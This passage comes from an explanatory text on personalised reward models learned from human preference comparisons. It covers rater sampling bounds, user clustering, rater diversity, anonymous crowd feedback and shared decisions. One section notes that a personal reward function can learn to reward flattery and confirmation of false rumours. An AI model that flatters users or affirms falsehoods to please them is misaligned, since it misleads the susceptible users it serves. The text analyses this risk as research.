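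A developer also has to decide whether to get more raters or more answers from each. Barreto and colleagues prove a bound on how far a model's error on its training data can be from its true error. The bound depends on

(V_within / n + V_between) / m,

where m is the number of raters and n the number of answers from each, V_within is how much the error varies between one person's answers, and V_between is how much the average error varies between people. Suppose V_within is 0.2 and V_between is 0.05. With 100 answers from each of 100 people, the square root of the expression is 0.023. Unlimited answers from the same 100 people bring it down only to 0.022, but ten answers from each of 1,000 people bring it to 0.008.

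It is sensible to collect a moderate number of answers from each of many people. The bound, taken literally, implies that it would be better to have 10,000 people answer once each, but a rater label that appears only once gives no information about what that person's answers have in common.

### Sorting users into types

An older approach assumes that users come in a few types. In *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2015) first count each user's net wins for each item, which is the number of times the user chose it minus the number of times they rejected it. Someone who picks A over B, A over C and B over C has net wins of (2, 0, −2) for A, B and C, and someone with the opposite taste has (−2, 0, 2). With 100 items, this reduces 4,950 possible comparisons to 100 numbers, which are much less noisy. The algorithm groups users with similar numbers and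 fits one Bradley–Terry model per group. They prove that it recovers nearly everyone's scores even if it puts a few people in the wrong group. If there are about as many items as users, each user needs roughly r² comparisons for r types, times logarithmic factors.

This method suits two strictly opposed camps better than a continuous range of tastes like the artwork raters'. It also scores only the items in the data, whereas φ can score a reply that nobody has seen. Bose and colleagues' model includes types as a special case, in which each user puts all their weight on one basis score, but it also allows most users to be mixtures, with weight on several scores.

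### How different must the raters be?

Features learned from a crowd's comparisons can capture only the distinctions that affect the crowd's choices. Suppose every rater's weights on religion and practical detail are proportional to (1, 1). Their choices depend only on the sum of the two, so training can't separate them, and the learned features can't represent a new user with weights of (1, −1). Adding raters with a different mixture, such as (1, 2), solves the problem because the two weight vectors span both dimensions, so the raters don't need to have opposite preferences.

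Kang's theorem gives a precise condition of this kind. In its setting, users return repeatedly, the system shows each user some replies, and it refits the features and weights after every choice. Regret is the reward a user loses because the system's top reply isn't the best one for them. Kang states that total regret stays below a fixed limit, however long the system runs, if and only if the users' weight vectors span every direction of feature space that could change someone's best reply. Without this diversity, regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds. That is a mild failure, since a logarithm only doubles between the thousandth round and the millionth. The theorem therefore gives the condition for personalisation to be as efficient as possible, and a less diverse group of users can still benefit.

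The theorem assumes a fixed, finite set of users the system can recognise, and a true reward that is a weighted sum of shared features. The possible reward functions must form a compact set, which roughly means they are bounded and vary smoothly. Each user's best reply must also beat the second best by at least a fixed margin.

The last two assumptions seem to make the diversity condition redundant. Diversity fails only if two candidate models can give nearly identical rewards yet recommend different replies. But if the best reply always leads by a fixed margin, two models whose rewards differ by less than half that margin must recommend the same reply, and compactness rules out rewards that are close on average but far apart for a few replies. Kang's theorem for data collected in advance gets the fast rate from these assumptions without a diversity condition. The simulations don't show whether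 diversity is necessary, because the online simulation used a single set of ten users who met the condition. The example with weights of (1, 1) is still a good reason to recruit varied raters, but it concerns newcomers, whom the theorem doesn't cover.

### Learning from an anonymous crowd

Many existing datasets have no labels identifying the raters. In *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) propose a method that can work without them and test it on simulated robots and vehicles.

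A network first turns each motion into a vector, without using anybody's answers. For each comparison, the method subtracts the rejected motion's vector from the chosen one's, as in an ordinary fit. Principal component analysis then finds the few perpendicular directions along which these differences vary most. The method keeps both ends of each direction, so "more speed" and "less speed" are separate candidates. After a new user answers some questions, the method weights each candidate in proportion to the geometric mean of the probabilities it assigned to the user's answers. If the chosen motion is always one unit faster than the rejected one, "more speed" assigns each answer a probability of 73% and "less speed" 27%. With only those two candidates, the user's net weight on speed is 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46.

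Anonymous answers can't show whether a crowd is split or indifferent, but this method doesn't require that information. It uses the crowd's data to find directions, and the new user says which end of each is better. The crowd's answers have little effect on the directions, because reversing an answer turns d into −d, which is just as far from zero along the same line. The answers can affect the result only through the average difference, which is about 0 in an evenly split crowd. The directions therefore mostly reflect how the motions in the data differ.

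The method makes up for the missing labels by assuming that people care about the ways the options vary most. It could therefore miss a small difference that matters a lot to people, such as one offensive word in a long reply. It also assumes that preferences are roughly linear in the learned vectors, and the developer must set the number of directions in advance.

In the hardest tests, each user wanted a robot in a simulated kitchen to do a different task, such as opening the microwave or moving the kettle. Kalra and colleagues also tested a version that uses rater labels to learn the vectors.

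| | Answers predicted: pooled | Anonymous | With labels | Tasks completed: pooled | Anonymous | With labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two tasks | 50% | 90% | 100% | 27% | 33% | 83% |
| Three tasks | 53% | 83% | 84% | 18% | 24% | 80% |
| Four tasks | 55% | 72% | 78% | 0% | 5% | 66% |

With four tasks, the anonymous version predicted 72% of answers, but the robot trained on its rewards did what the user wanted only 5% of the time. A robot searches for the motion with the highest reward, so errors that rarely matter in ordinary comparisons can ruin the result. In a simpler task, reaching for one of four targets, the anonymous version came close to the labelled one on both measures. Developers should keep rater labels if they can, and otherwise test the resulting behaviour as well as the predictions.

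### Users whom a few answers misplace

Suppose most people like a feature and a new user has a weight of −1 on it. Asked about pairs one unit apart, this user will pick the option with less of the feature 73% of the time. After five such questions, there is a 12% chance that most of the answers wrongly suggest the user likes the feature. After 15, the chance is about 3%. A prior centred on the majority's taste makes this error more likely, as in partial pooling.

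*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticises earlier methods for reducing each user to a single point with no measure of uncertainty, and proposes one that tracks it. Tracking uncertainty is a good way to deal with having too few questions, because while the sign of a weight is uncertain, the system can ask another question or choose a reply that would suit the user either way.

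If the features can't express a user's taste, predictions for that user would stay poor even after dozens of answers. The developer would need to find raters who share the taste, then add new features. The developer can't identify these users from average accuracy. In the PRISM test, each new user had only about four answers left for testing, which is enough to establish a gain across 643 people but far too few to tell whether the method failed any one of them.

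### What a user likes and what is good for them

A personal reward function learns to reward whatever the user picks, including flattery and confirmation of false rumours. A pooled model rewards flattery only if users overall prefer it, so personalisation could make things worse for the people most susceptible to flattery. Personalisation may also harm other people, because a user's choices between replies contain little information about how the replies affect anyone else.

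Barreto and colleagues note that developers can easily add features for agreed qualities such as safety and factual accuracy. A developer could give each of these features the same weight for every user and let only the other weights vary. But in a weighted sum, a strong enough personal taste outweighs any fixed bonus. If a false reply scores 3 points higher on a user's personal weights and accuracy adds 2 points, the false reply still ranks first. It is safer to discard replies that fail a minimum standard and apply the personal weights to the rest, much as the loan applicants first ruled out changes they found too demanding.

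This handles clear cases such as dangerous instructions. It helps less when every available reply is accurate and harmless but the user would be better off with less reassurance. The tests of personal weights described here measured how well a model predicts choices, or which reply someone prefers immediately. To find out whether personalisation is good for people, researchers would have to ask them weeks later, or let them inspect and correct their fitted weights, as the food charity's participants could.

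### Decisions that bind everyone

A separate reward function for each user works when each user can get a different reply. Some decisions have to be shared, such as which pantry gets a donation, which patient gets a kidney, and what minimum standard all replies must meet. Individual reward functions can't make these decisions, but they can be inputs to a group rule that does.

Fitting a separate reward function for each user brings back the problem of comparing people's scales. When Poddar and colleagues trained one robot controller for many users, the fitted rewards differed enormously in size from user to user. They fixed this training problem by replacing each option's reward with the average probability that the user would prefer it to the other options in the data, which is always between 0 and 1. But a developer who adds up these probabilities over users to make a shared decision is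 again using the Borda count, whose result can change with the list of options.
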